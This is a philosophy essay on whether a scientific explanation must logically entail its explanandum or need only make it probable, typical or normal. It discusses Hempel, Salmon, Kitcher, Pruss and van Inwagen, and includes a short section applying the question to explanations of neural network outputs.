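# Must an explanation entail what it explains? Entailment, probability, typicality and normality

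## What it means for an explanation to support what it explains

An explanation gives a reason why something happened or why some pattern holds. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about how closely that reason must be linked to what it explains. Some hold that a full explanation must logically guarantee its outcome, so that accepting the explanation and denying the outcome would be a contradiction. Others require only that the explanation make the outcome very likely, or typical, or what normally follows. The same question now applies to the explanations researchers offer of why a neural network produced a particular output.

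In *Abduction as belief revision*, Boutilier and Becher (1995) treat "the sprinkler was on" as a perfectly reasonable explanation for wet grass. Yet a sprinkler that is on does not guarantee wet grass, because a tarpaulin may cover the lawn or the water pressure may drop.

A why-question, such as "Why is the grass wet?", is a request for an explanation of why something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets aside several other uses of "explain", such as explaining what a word means or how to bake a pie. Accurate description is not enough to answer a why-question. A bird guide can get every detail of a species' plumage right without explaining why the species has it.

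Why-questions are often less definite than they look. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who asks this may want to know why Adam ate the apple instead of throwing it away, or why he chose it over the other fruits. "Because he was hungry" may answer the first question, but it doesn't answer the second. Below, the question about the lawn is always why the grass is wet rather than dry.

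The explanandum is the thing to be explained, and the explanans consists of the facts or statements that explain it. The terms come from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, who took them from the Latin *explanare*. For them the explanandum is the sentence that describes the phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, later named the two separately, as the "explanandum statement" and the "explanandum phenomenon". The distinction matters because logical relations such as entailment hold between statements about things like water and grass, not between the things themselves.

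Explanations also rely on background assumptions, which speaker and listener take for granted. Write A for the explanans, B for the explanandum and T for the background assumptions. Given T, A entails B if B cannot be false when A and T are true. To show that entailment fails, we need only find one possible situation in which A and T are true and B is false. The lawn being covered by a tarpaulin is such a situation, and it counts even though the actual lawn was uncovered that morning.

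Whether an explanation entails what it explains depends heavily on the background assumptions T. Suppose T includes the assumptions that nothing covers the lawn, that the water pressure is steady and that under those conditions a running sprinkler always wets the grass. T now excludes the tarpaulin, so T and "The sprinkler is running" together entail "The grass is wet". But any explanans A can be made to entail any explanandum B by adding "if A, then B" to T. A claim of entailment is therefore only as interesting as the assumptions behind it, and whoever makes the claim has to state them. The premises also don't have to be true. "This thing is a bird" and "All birds fly" together entail "This thing flies", even though some birds, such as penguins, don't fly.

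Entailment is not enough to make an explanation. "The grass is wet" entails itself but does not explain why the grass is wet. The dispute is over whether entailment is necessary for a full explanation.

### Four relations, and what new information does to them

Four relations between explanans and explanandum are in contention:

- A entails B: given T, there is no possible situation in which A is true and B is false.
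- A makes B highly probable: the probability of B, given A and T, is close to 1.
- A makes B typical: among the cases in a specified set where A holds, B holds in all but a very small share, as judged by a specified measure.
- A makes B normal: B holds in the most normal situations in which A holds, whatever happens in the stranger ones.

Hempel came to accept that an explanation resting on statistical laws need only make what it explains highly probable. The notion of typicality comes from the physics of gases, where Goldstein defends it in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*. *Typical* (2022) extends it to everyday facts, such as the fact that bobcats typically have short tails. Boutilier and Becher use normality.

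Unlike probability, typicality and normality, entailment is monotonic, which means that adding premises never destroys it. Suppose the premises that the sprinkler is running, the lawn is uncovered and the water pressure is steady entail that the grass is wet. They still entail it if we add that today is Tuesday. They also still entail it if we add that a tarpaulin covers the lawn, but this contradicts the premise that the lawn is uncovered, so we have to drop that premise.

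High probability, typicality and normality give only defeasible support, meaning that adding true premises can remove it. Wet grass is very probable given that the sprinkler is on, but improbable if a tarpaulin also covers the lawn. Likewise, the grass gets wet on nearly all mornings when the sprinkler is on, but not on nearly all mornings when there is also a tarpaulin. In both cases, the premise that the sprinkler was on remains true after the tarpaulin is added, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the grass is wet.

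The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways this can happen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, such as a report from a neighbour who walked across the lawn and found it dry. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the usual link between premises and conclusion holds in this case, such as news that the water pressure has fallen. The tarpaulin is arguably both kinds of defeater, since a covered lawn is normally dry.

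People who ask why the grass is wet already know that it is wet, and learning about a tarpaulin would not make them doubt it. So "support" has to mean the support that A would give to B for someone who did not yet believe B. In Boutilier and Becher's theory, the agent sets aside the belief that the grass is wet and checks whether accepting the explanation would restore it.

### Two meanings of "defeasible explanation"

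The phrase "defeasible explanation" can mean that the explanans supports the explanandum defeasibly, as the sprinkler being on supports the grass being wet. It can also mean that people may have to withdraw their claim that something is the explanation. For example, someone sees wet grass, concludes that the sprinkler was on, and then learns that the sprinkler is broken and that it rained overnight. The failed inference went from the wet grass to its cause, the opposite direction from the support an explanans gives.

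Whether an explanation entails what it explains is a separate question from whether it is correct. The strengthened explanation, with its bare lawn, steady pressure and exceptionless generalisation about sprinklers, entails that the grass is wet. If it turns out that the sprinkler never ran, the entailment still holds but the explanation is wrong. Hempel and Oppenheim required the explanans to be true, and they held that when later evidence shows an accepted explanans to be false, the account was never a correct explanation, however good the earlier evidence for it. Now suppose that someone stood on the lawn and watched the water land on the grass. That person has almost no reason to doubt that the sprinkler is the explanation, yet "the sprinkler was on" still does not entail "the grass is wet".

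The dispute is only about the support an explanation gives to what it explains. The fact that scientists revise their explanations does not settle whether a correct explanation must entail its explanandum. Losing this support is easy to confuse with giving up the explanation, because one discovery can cause both. Someone who learns that a tarpaulin covered the lawn all night loses the support that the sprinkler gave for the grass being wet, and also stops believing that the sprinkler wet it. Specialist terminology helps a little to separate the two. The Stanford entry on defeasible reasoning reserves that term for inferences from what normally happens and excludes inference to the best explanation, though it describes the exclusion as somewhat artificial.

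### Single events, general patterns and shortened explanations

An explanandum may be a single event, which philosophers call a token explanandum, or something general, such as a law. Hempel and Oppenheim give an example of each. When an observer in a rowing boat sees an oar that looks bent where it enters the water, the law of refraction helps to explain that one appearance. Classical physics explains the law itself by deriving it from the wave theory of light.

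Patterns are easier to entail than particular events. Suppose the sprinkler ran on all 30 mornings in June, and on at most two of them something kept it from wetting the grass. It follows deductively that the grass got wet on at least 28 mornings, but not that it got wet on June 12. Someone can therefore accept an entailing explanation of the pattern and deny that one is available for a given morning. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, notices that the rival camps favour different examples for something like this reason. The view that explanation is inference looks strongest when one law is derived from another, as when Kepler's laws are derived from Newton's theory. Plane crashes and other disasters suit the view that to explain is to give causes. Salmon adds that Hempel and his allies nonetheless drew most of their examples from particular facts.

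The explanations people give are also short. Hempel and Oppenheim consider the explanation that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. They hold that such explanations leave out premises, sometimes because the premises are obvious and sometimes in the hope that somebody could supply them with effort. That hope is reasonable when the explanation is that a lump of sugar disappeared because someone put it into hot tea, but not when a critic traces the peculiarities of an artist's work to a neurosis, since no one knows which premises would let us derive the peculiarities from the neurosis.

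A defender of entailment can use this to answer the tarpaulin example by saying that "the sprinkler was on" abbreviates a full explanation, which includes the bare lawn and the other relevant conditions. Michael Scriven's inkwell example tests how far this reply extends. A knee hits a desk and the inkwell tips over, and "the impact of my knee caused it" seems to explain the event without any law or deduction. Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" here tacitly claims a law: whenever a knee hits a table that holds an inkwell, and certain further conditions are met, the inkwell tips over.

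An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Explanation* distinguishes two readings of this reply. The sentence about the knee might already contain the whole argument implicitly, or it might be only a sketch, to be judged against the whole argument as an ideal. Peter Railton developed the second reading with his "ideal explanatory text", which contains all the causal and law-based information relevant to an outcome. On his account, ordinary explanations work by conveying some of that information, but almost anything true of the text does so. Railton recognised that even "the relevant ideal text contains more than 100 words in English" would count as an explanation of a radioactive decay. Also, most people who blame the knee do not know the hidden law, and it is hard to see how an argument they do not know could be the source of their understanding.

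Boutilier and Becher raise a different problem, which seems more serious for the lawn example. To use the full explanation, a person would have to know that every exceptional condition is absent, and no one can list them all: besides the tarpaulin and the water pressure, there are blocked nozzles, thirsty dogs and so on. The appeal to abbreviation looks strong when the missing premises are few and familiar, as with the sugar, but when the list is endless, we can at best assert that some full explanation exists.

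### Arguments and reports of causes

Much of this comes from a disagreement about what sort of thing an explanation is. For Hempel, it is an argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* quotes his definition, which says that the argument shows that the phenomenon "was to be expected" in virtue of certain facts. On this view, we must ask how strongly the premises support the conclusion, as with any other argument.

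The alternative is that an explanation reports what produced the event. Salmon holds that explanations reveal the mechanisms, causal or otherwise, behind the facts, and Railton agrees. For example, the decay of an atom in a given minute may be quite improbable even though strict statistical laws govern it. An argument that the decay was to be expected would be a bad one. But a report of the process and its laws could still be correct, and for Salmon and Railton it would explain the decay.

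Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, goes further and counts any information about an event's causal history as explanatory, even purely negative information. In one of his examples, someone asks why the CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, and the answer is that it was a coincidence, with no plot behind it. That answer doesn't make the man's presence probable, let alone certain, but it tells the questioner something about how the event came about.

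If Lewis is right, the explanations people give one another need not entail what they explain. Entailment could still be a condition on the whole explanation, which for Lewis is the complete truth about an event's causal history, far more than anyone could know. But he does not require it even there. He writes that the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the other causes of a car crash may together make it inevitable, or may only make it very likely, or may just raise its probability by a large amount.

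The argument view has a weakness that the report view lacks, which is that it may count mere evidence for a fact as an explanation of it. Wet grass can be a good reason to believe that it rained, so an account based only on support may imply that the wet grass explains the rain. Boutilier and Becher accept this consequence for their own theory and say that distinguishing causes from mere evidence would require a fuller account of causation.

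### Why people want explanations of neural networks

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers that stand for something such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question. The network multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The output may be a label such as "cat", or a probability for each word that could come next. A training procedure sets the weights, not a programmer. It runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large network has billions of weights, and reading through them tells a person almost nothing about why one photograph came out as "cat" and another as "dog". Williams, Oldenburg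 and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, mention practical reasons for wanting to know, including controlling what a network does, understanding how it will generalise and detecting deception.

Entailment is easy to get here, unlike in the lawn example. A network's output follows with certainty from its weights, the input, the exact rules of the arithmetic and the results of any random choices. This explanation is complete but nearly useless, because it amounts to running the program again. Researchers therefore look for much shorter explanations. In mechanistic interpretability, for instance, they treat a network as a system of interacting mechanisms, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, and try to find the few that matter for a given behaviour. Such an explanation leaves out most of the arithmetic, so the output is no longer guaranteed to follow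 from it.

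## The view that an explanation must entail what it explains

The idea that explaining something means deducing it goes back at least to Aristotle. He held that scientific understanding comes from a demonstration, which is a deduction from premises that are true, more basic than the conclusion and explanatory of it. Hubert (2023), in *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality*, illustrates the form with the syllogism that all ravens are birds and all birds have wings, so all ravens have wings. But Hubert points out that in ethics and politics, Aristotle accepted premises and conclusions that hold only "for the most part".

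Aristotle did not think that every valid deduction explains its conclusion. In *Posterior Analytics*, he compares two arguments about the planets. The first infers that the planets are near from the premises that they do not twinkle and that whatever does not twinkle is near. The second infers that the planets do not twinkle from the premises that they are near and that whatever is near does not twinkle. Both are valid, and Aristotle accepts all the premises. But only the second gives the reason why its conclusion is true, since the planets' nearness explains why they do not twinkle, and not the other way round.

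### The deductive-nomological model

Hempel and Oppenheim gave the modern version in 1948. Philosophers call it the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". It sets four conditions on an explanation:

- The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction would fail without them.
- The explanans has empirical content, so that experiment or observation could in principle test it.
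- The explanans is true.

Hempel and Oppenheim's first condition on an explanation is that it must entail what it explains. They defend this in half a sentence, saying that otherwise the explanans "would not constitute adequate grounds for the explanandum". This assumes that adequate grounds must be conclusive, which is what their critics deny.

Hempel and Oppenheim's opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury drops briefly before it rises fast. The particular facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The glass warms and expands while the mercury is still cool, which gives the mercury more room, so its surface falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands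 more than the glass did, and the column rises. The deduction needs the law about conduction because if heat passed through the glass at once, the column would only rise. It also needs premises that Hempel and Oppenheim leave out, such as that the glass does not crack. They claim only that if the statements of the facts and laws are "adequately and completely formulated", they entail the result.

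The demand for laws excludes empty deductions, such as that of "The grass is wet" from itself. But a true generalisation is not always enough. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of a school board whose members all happen to be bald. It follows that Harry Smith, who sits on the board, is bald, but his membership does not explain his baldness. Philosophers have found it very hard to say what separates laws from such accidents. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, compares the statement that no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kg with the same statement about enriched uranium. Both may well be true, but only the one about uranium is a law, because a few kilograms of enriched uranium make a critical mass, while nothing in physics prevents someone from building the gold sphere.

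### Deductions that do not explain

Even deductions from genuine laws can fail to explain. The best-known example is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. A pole of height *h* stands on flat ground, and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the shadow has length *s* = *h* / tan θ. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the deduction seems to explain the shadow's length. But we can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, since *h* = *s* tan θ, and hardly anyone would say that the shadow's length explains the pole's height. According to Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, the reason seems to be that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. Aristotle's example of the planets raises the same difficulty.

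The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another case, due to Salmon. All males who regularly take birth-control pills fail to get pregnant; John Jones is a male who regularly takes them; so John Jones fails to get pregnant. The premises can both be true, and the deduction is valid. But the pills are irrelevant to this outcome, since Jones would not have become pregnant without them.

These cases show that entailment from laws is not sufficient for explanation. They don't show that it is unnecessary, which would take an explanation that does not entail its explanandum. The Stanford entry describes two responses. One is to keep the deductive requirement and add whatever is needed to account for direction and relevance. The other is to conclude that deduction is not what makes something an explanation. Bromberger took the first. He denied that every deduction of Hempel and Oppenheim's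 kind answers a why-question, but he still required deductive answers to meet their conditions. The first response is harder to defend if what needs adding is causation, because then the height of the pole might explain the shadow by causing it, whether or not anyone can complete the deduction.

### The argument from contrast

The most direct argument for requiring entailment is that when we ask why B happened, we want to know why it happened rather than not. If A could be true while B was false, then A leaves open whether B happens. A therefore doesn't explain why B happened rather than not, and is at best part of an explanation.

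Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, applies this reasoning to electrons. Each electron in a beam that hits a barrier has a probability of 0.9 of bouncing back and 0.1 of tunnelling through. Suppose one bounces back and another tunnels through. Anyone who asks why the second tunnelled through rather than bouncing back wants to know how it differed from electrons that bounce back, and according to quantum mechanics there is no such difference. Kitcher holds that we understand the first electron's behaviour no better, even though it was likely, because nothing distinguishes that electron from those that tunnelled through.

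Kitcher borrows the form of the question from Bas van Fraassen, who holds that "Why P?" always means "Why P rather than these alternatives?" In Kitcher's reconstruction of Hempel's ideal, a complete answer entails that P is true and that each alternative is false.

An answer can exclude the alternatives to P without entailing P. Suppose someone asks why the lawn is wet rather than white with frost, and the answer is that the temperature stayed at ten degrees all night. This excludes frost but doesn't entail that the lawn is wet, since a lawn can stay dry on a warm night. The answer is good because the questioner already assumes that the lawn is either wet or frosty. On van Fraassen's account, every why-question presupposes that exactly one of the listed possibilities is true. So the argument supports full entailment only where the contrast is between P and not-P, as when the question is why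 the lawn is wet rather than dry. Many questions are narrower, such as why Adam chose the apple over the other fruits.

A vending machine example poses a harder problem for the argument, because the contrast is simply between an event happening and not happening. J. L. Mackie imagined a machine that never gives out a candy bar unless someone puts in a shilling, but sometimes, by chance, takes the shilling and gives nothing. When someone puts in a shilling and a bar comes out, Mackie holds that inserting the coin caused the bar to come out, since there would have been no bar without it. Salmon adds that it also explains why the bar came out. But the fact that the coin was inserted does not entail that a bar came out, and adding further facts about the machine would not change this, because its failures are truly random.

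A deductivist, someone who holds that all explanations are deductive, can reply that the coin explains only why a bar was possible. If the machine took a shilling yesterday and gave nothing, the deductivist is right that today's shilling does not explain why it paid out today and not yesterday. But suppose that a bar came out at noon, when someone had put in a coin, and none came out at one o'clock, when nobody had. The coin explains this difference, although it did not guarantee the bar at noon. Someone who asks "Why this rather than that?" may want to know only what made the difference, and that need not guarantee the outcome. The contrast argument therefore works for someone who wants to know why the outcome could not have failed to occur, but not everyone who asks why wants to know that.

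Mackie also described a generous machine, which always gives a bar for a shilling and sometimes gives one for nothing. He denied that the coin causes the bar there, because a bar might have come out anyway. Salmon concludes that deductivists have things backwards, since their view implies that the coin causes the bar without explaining it in the unreliable machine, and explains the bar without causing it in the generous one. The claim that the coin is not a cause in the generous machine is less secure, since people who pay and get a bar would naturally say that their coin produced it. Only the unreliable machine bears on whether an explanation must entail what it explains.

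### From what we should expect to what had to happen

Hempel also wanted explanations to be deductions because he thought we understand an event when the account of it shows that it was to be expected. His example is something John Dewey noticed while washing up. Dewey took glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew for a while, stopped and then went back in. The tumblers had trapped cool air, which the hot glass warmed, so the air expanded and pushed the soap film outwards. Then the glass and the air cooled and the bubbles shrank. Hempel and Oppenheim also tied explanation to prediction, holding that a fully adequate explanans would have let us predict the event if we had known it in time.

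But we can expect something without being certain of it. We expect an event with a probability of 0.99, which is why Hempel could accept statistical explanations. Having good reason to expect something also doesn't mean we can explain it. A sharp fall in a barometer gives good reason to expect a storm, but even if a strict law connected the two, as Salmon asks us to suppose, the fall wouldn't explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both.

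This line of thought leads to entailment only if we replace "was to be expected" with "had to happen". Salmon calls the resulting view the modal conception of explanation. We begin with an event that, for all we know, might not have occurred, and we explain it by showing that the laws and conditions made it necessary. If determinism is true, so that earlier conditions and the laws fix everything that happens, every event has an explanation in principle; otherwise, some events have none.

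The philosopher D. H. Mellor tried to avoid that last result by letting necessity come in degrees. In *Probable Explanation* (1976), he starts from the thesis that a good explanation raises the probability of what it explains or makes it high, and that the more it does so, the better it is. As Salmon reads him, a high probability amounts to partial entailment, and full entailment is the limiting case. Salmon doubts that partial entailment makes sense. To measure it, one must first assign a weight to every statement in the language before looking at any evidence, and there are infinitely many ways to do that and no basis for choosing among them. He concludes that the modal conception allows only deductive explanations, which he thinks is untenable given the strong signs from physics that the world is not deterministic.

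The modal conception's stronger premise also needs an argument. The obvious one is that if the event could still have failed to happen, something remains unexplained, which repeats the argument from contrast. The appeal to expectation therefore adds little independent support for entailment.

### The abbreviation defence

Deductivists answer cases like the tarpaulin by treating everyday explanations as abbreviations. Hempel limits this answer, calling an explanation's incompleteness "rather harmless" when it leaves out only laws and facts that everyone takes for granted.

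He contrasts it with one of Freud's explanations. In September, Freud noticed that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" under the correct date. A patient had announced that she would arrive on October 20, he had few patients at the time, and he concluded that the slip expressed a wish that she were already there. Hempel generously supplies the missing law that when people with a strong wish make a slip, the slip takes a form that expresses the wish. Even with this law, it follows only that Freud's slip would express his wish in some way, not that he would write that date in that place. Hempel calls this a partial explanation. Appealing to tacit premises therefore does not make every explanation fit the entailment view, because the premises have to entail the explanandum as the speaker described it.

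Scriven objected that many short explanations are not abbreviations. For example, we might say that a car radiator burst because the car stood outside overnight without antifreeze and the temperature fell to 10°F. If somebody challenges this, we can cite the law that water expands when it freezes. For Scriven, the law then justifies the explanation but was never a missing part of it, much as Hempel and Oppenheim did not ask people to list the rules of logic among their premises. William Dray, writing about history, similarly denies in *The Doctrine of Implicit Law* that an explanation is incomplete until someone specifies the law behind it.

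Scriven's objection is stronger against the demand that explanations state laws than against the demand that they entail what they explain. Suppose the law about freezing water is a background assumption or a rule of inference rather than a premise. If the law has no exceptions and the other conditions hold, the cold night still guarantees that the radiator bursts.

Boutilier and Becher raised a more serious problem about exceptional conditions that nobody can list. Hempel's hidden law about the knee and the inkwell holds only under certain further conditions, K, which include a hard enough blow, "etc." If K is a definite list, someone can usually think of a case that satisfies the list but in which the inkwell stays upright, perhaps because it is glued to the table. If K means "whatever else it takes for the inkwell to tip over", the entailment holds but the law is trivial. Late in his career,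 Hempel struggled with a related difficulty, which he discussed under the name "provisos".

Deductivists can take a middle position by saying that some conditions held which, together with the blow, made the inkwell tip over as a matter of law, even though nobody can list them all. This premise is not trivial, and together with the fact that the knee hit the table, it entails that the inkwell tipped over. But it adds little to the everyday explanation except the claim that the outcome was determined. Whether the outcome was determined depends on physics, not on what "because" means. In the case of Mackie's unreliable machine, "because I put a shilling in" cannot be short for a deduction that includes hidden conditions, because no such conditions guaranteed the candy bar.

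### Kitcher's deductivism

Kitcher accepts that the world may contain such chances but still defends the view that explanations must be deductive. He calls this view "deductive chauvinism", a label that began as a criticism. The view fits his wider theory that science explains by deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument, but he notes that one could hold either without the other.

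When doctors explain a recovery by saying that most patients who take the drug recover, Kitcher thinks the statistic stands in for unknown facts about the patient that, together with the drug, guaranteed the recovery. The high probability is evidence that there are such facts. In the case of the electrons, there are none. Quantum mechanics may give the best account that nature allows, he says, but it still does not explain why this electron went through.

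He suggests that we think otherwise because we confuse this question with others that have good answers. One is why the probability of bouncing back is 0.9, which we can deduce from the theory. Someone who asks why the electron tunnelled through may also be wondering how a particle could get through a solid object at all, and showing that the probability of tunnelling is above zero is enough to answer that.

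Salmon objects that, if deductivists are right about chance events, science can explain why such an event had a certain probability but never why it happened. Science can explain equally well why events that never occurred had the probabilities they had. Because quantum mechanics also governs the small parts of everything large, the same limit may apply to all particular events. Yet people need explanations of particular events, for instance when a court has to decide who is liable for the collapse of an oil tank.

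John Watkins, another deductivist, answered that when the numbers are large enough, a statistical law is physically equivalent to an exceptionless one, from which the result follows deductively. For example, 10 milligrams of the radioactive gas radon contain more than 10<sup>19</sup> atoms. After 7.64 days, or two half-lives, the chance that between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams remain differs from 1 only after about a million billion decimal places. But the statistical law still allows exceptions, so Watkins's deduction uses a stronger premise than the law of decay.

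Kitcher deals with large objects by idealising them. When a house in Minnesota floods while its owners are away for the winter, we explain the flood by treating the house as a simple thermal system with perfectly cylindrical pipes and deducing that such a system floods. Similarly, we can prove that a gun on flat ground has its greatest range at an elevation of 45 degrees if we treat the cannonball as a point moving through a vacuum. Air resistance, uneven ground and lopsided cannonballs probably kept real guns from behaving exactly like that. Kitcher therefore adds an estimate of how far the real case is likely to depart from the ideal one. For the house, the estimate has to cover the minute chance that its particles do something extraordinary and prevent the flood.

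This keeps the deduction, but its conclusion is about the idealised house. To explain the flood in the real house, Kitcher relies on the judgement that the real outcome is very unlikely to differ much from the idealised one. The premises about the real house therefore make the real flood overwhelmingly likely without entailing it.

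## Whether a sufficient reason or a full ground must necessitate

Kitcher could accept that some events have no explanation, but the principle of sufficient reason holds that every truth has one. In Leibniz's version, no fact is true without a sufficient reason why it is so and not otherwise. If explanations must also entail what they explain, the principle seems to imply that nothing could have been different.

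### Van Inwagen's argument

A truth is necessary if it could not have been false, and contingent if it could have been. That 7 is a prime number is necessary, while that the sprinkler ran this morning is contingent. In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), Peter van Inwagen argued that the principle of sufficient reason leaves no room for contingent truths, and Jonathan Bennett made a similar argument a year later. Levey (2016), in *The Paradox of Sufficient Reason*, defines a sufficient reason for a truth as one that both entails and explains it. On that definition, the argument runs as follows:

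1. Suppose that some truths are contingent, and let C be the conjunction of all of them.
2. C is itself contingent, because it would have been false if any of its parts had been false.
3. By the principle, C has a sufficient reason, G. G is true, so it is either contingent or necessary.
4. Suppose G is contingent. Then G is one of the parts of C. Whatever explains a conjunction explains each part of it, so G explains itself. But no contingent truth explains itself.
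5. Suppose instead that G is necessary. A sufficient reason entails what it explains, so G entails C. Whatever a necessary truth entails is also necessary, so C is necessary, which contradicts step 2.
6. So if the principle is true, there are no contingent truths.

Only step 5 assumes that an explanation entails its explanandum. If G is true in every possible situation, and C is true in every situation in which G is true, then C is true in every possible situation. Without the entailment, G could be true in all possible situations and C in only some of them.

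Pruss (2009), in *Modal Fatalism*, reconstructs the argument without mentioning entailment, using the premise that no necessary proposition explains a contingent one. But the natural defence of this premise is that a necessary truth would still have been true if C had been false, and so can't be the reason C is true. This defence is the argument from contrast again, applied to all contingent truths at once.

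Critics of the principle usually take the argument to refute it, but some defenders of the principle dispute step 1. *The Principle of Sufficient Reason Defended* (2016) uses Cantor's theorem, a result about the sizes of infinite collections, to argue that no conjunction contains all the contingent truths. Levey reaches the same conclusion in another way. The sufficient reason for a conjunction of contingent truths cannot be necessary, or the conjunction would be necessary too, and it cannot be part of the conjunction, or it would explain itself. So it must be a contingent truth outside the conjunction. Levey keeps the entailment requirement but denies that there is such a thing as "all contingent truths".

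*The PSR and the Nature of Explanation* (Blado 2024) objects to the assumption in step 4 that whatever explains a conjunction explains each part. Suppose Bob's smoking explains why he has cancer and is in pain. Blado says the smoking need not explain the pain, which might come from a workout. But if the pain came from a workout, it is hard to see how the smoking explained more than the cancer.

### Pruss's reply

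Pruss (2002), in *Ex Nihilo Nihil Fit*, defends the principle of sufficient reason by denying that explanations entail what they explain. The law of gravitation, together with the planets' initial positions and velocities, explains why the planets move in ellipses. But it doesn't entail that they do, because some other force could have pushed them off course. Similarly, we can explain why a dog did not bark by saying that none of the possible causes of its barking occurred. This is a good explanation, but it entails the dog's silence only if a bark without a cause is impossible, and opponents of the principle tend to think it is possible.

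Pruss also appeals to statistical explanations. Cream spreads through a cup of coffee because random molecular motion is very likely to disperse it, but there is a tiny chance that it stays where it is.

Deductivists have answers to all three examples. They can say that the explanation of the orbits is abbreviated, and that the full version includes a premise that excludes other forces. In the dog's case, they can add the premise that every bark in fact has a cause. The explanation then entails the silence, even if that premise is only contingently true. Kitcher would say that the statistics explain why the cream was likely to spread, but not why it did.

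Pruss's argument from free choice is harder for van Inwagen to answer, because van Inwagen is a libertarian about free will. He holds that people sometimes choose freely and that nothing beforehand determines what they then choose. A standard objection is that such choices would be random. Pruss argues that a libertarian can answer this objection only by holding that free choices have explanations. If a puppet master made someone choose A over B, removing him and putting nothing in his place would leave the choice random, not free. So something about the person must explain the choice of A, even though everything about them beforehand was compatible with choosing B.

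A student might pick a graduate school because her spouse can study there too, although another school fits her interests better. She cares about both her spouse and her interests, and could have acted on either. Her concern for her spouse explains her choice without entailing it. If Pruss is right about such cases, a necessary truth could explain a contingent one. He suggests that necessary truths about God might explain C in this way: that God exists, freely decides what to create, and values things such as gradual development. These truths don't entail that God created this world, but Pruss holds that citing an event's cause and describing the cause's state before it acted is enough to explain the event.

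An obvious objection is that the student would have cared just as much about her spouse if she had chosen the other school, so her concern seems not to explain why she chose one school rather than the other. On Pruss's rough definition, an explanation shows why one thing happened rather than another if it explains the first and would not have explained the second, had the second happened instead. The student's concern for her spouse meets this definition, since nobody would cite it to explain why she went to the other school. But the definition doesn't require anything to explain why she acted on this concern and not on her academic interests. If we added to the explanation that she acted on it, the explanation would entail her choice, but the added fact is contingent and needs its own explanation. Pruss thinks that little remains to explain once we know that someone freely chose something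 for a given reason. If he is right, such a choice nearly explains itself, and step 4 is in doubt instead of step 5.

A libertarian could also accept that nothing fully explains which way a free choice goes, but deny that this makes the choice random. This reply would not challenge van Inwagen's argument, but the libertarian would have to say what else distinguishes a free choice from a random one.

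Another objection is that Pruss has changed the subject, since Leibniz meant a reason that leaves no alternative open. Pruss replies that "sufficient" can mean sufficient to explain. This seems fair, but he is then defending a weaker principle than the one Levey discusses, and van Inwagen's argument may still refute the stronger one.

Weakening the requirement from entailment to probability does not save the principle. Pruss considers a version of the argument, inspired by remarks by Peter Forrest, in which an explanation need only make its explanandum more likely than not. If G is necessary, conditioning on G changes nothing, so the probability of C given G is the probability of C, which must then exceed 1/2. Suppose that the principle holds in every possible world, and that a necessary truth explains the conjunction of contingent truths in each. The conjunctions for any two worlds contradict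 each other, yet each would have a probability above 1/2. The probability that one or the other is true would then exceed 1, which is impossible. Pruss therefore denies that an explanation has to make its explanandum probable.

### Grounding and the fact that there is nothing else

Many of the difficulties so far for the claim that an explanation must entail what it explains come from chance and free choice. One might therefore expect the claim to be safer for grounding, where neither plays a part. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first and the link between them is not causal. For instance, the crystalline structure of a vase grounds its fragility. The fact that grass is green and the fact that snow is white are each a partial ground of the fact that grass is green and snow is white, and together they are a full ground.

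Facts necessitate another fact if they cannot all hold without it. This is entailment between facts instead of statements. Skiles (2014), in *Against Grounding Necessitarianism*, reports that most philosophers who write about grounding think that full grounds necessitate what they ground. Richardson (2019) traces the appeal of this view partly to the idea that full grounds must necessitate what they ground because they fully explain it, and partly to a supposed link between grounding and the essences of things. Trogdon, in *Grounding*, argues for the view from claims about essence and a broadly epistemic constraint on grounding.

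General facts are the standard test of whether a full ground must necessitate. Suppose that the world contains only three things, *a*, *b* and *c*, and that all three are F. The fact that everything is F seems to be grounded in the facts that *a* is F, that *b* is F and that *c* is F. But these three facts don't necessitate that everything is F, because they could have held in a world that also contained a fourth thing, *d*, which was not F.

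Defenders of necessitation add a totality fact, the fact that *a*, *b* and *c* are all the things there are. It then follows that everything is F, because everything is *a*, *b* or *c*, and each of these is F.

Skiles argues that this remedy fails for generalisations about only some things. Suppose every tree on the campus of the University of Notre Dame is less than 105 feet tall. The heights of the campus trees, together with a list of everything that exists, do not necessitate this. If the university annexed Sequoia National Forest, the same things would exist and the old campus trees would be no taller, but the campus would include giant sequoias over 105 feet tall.

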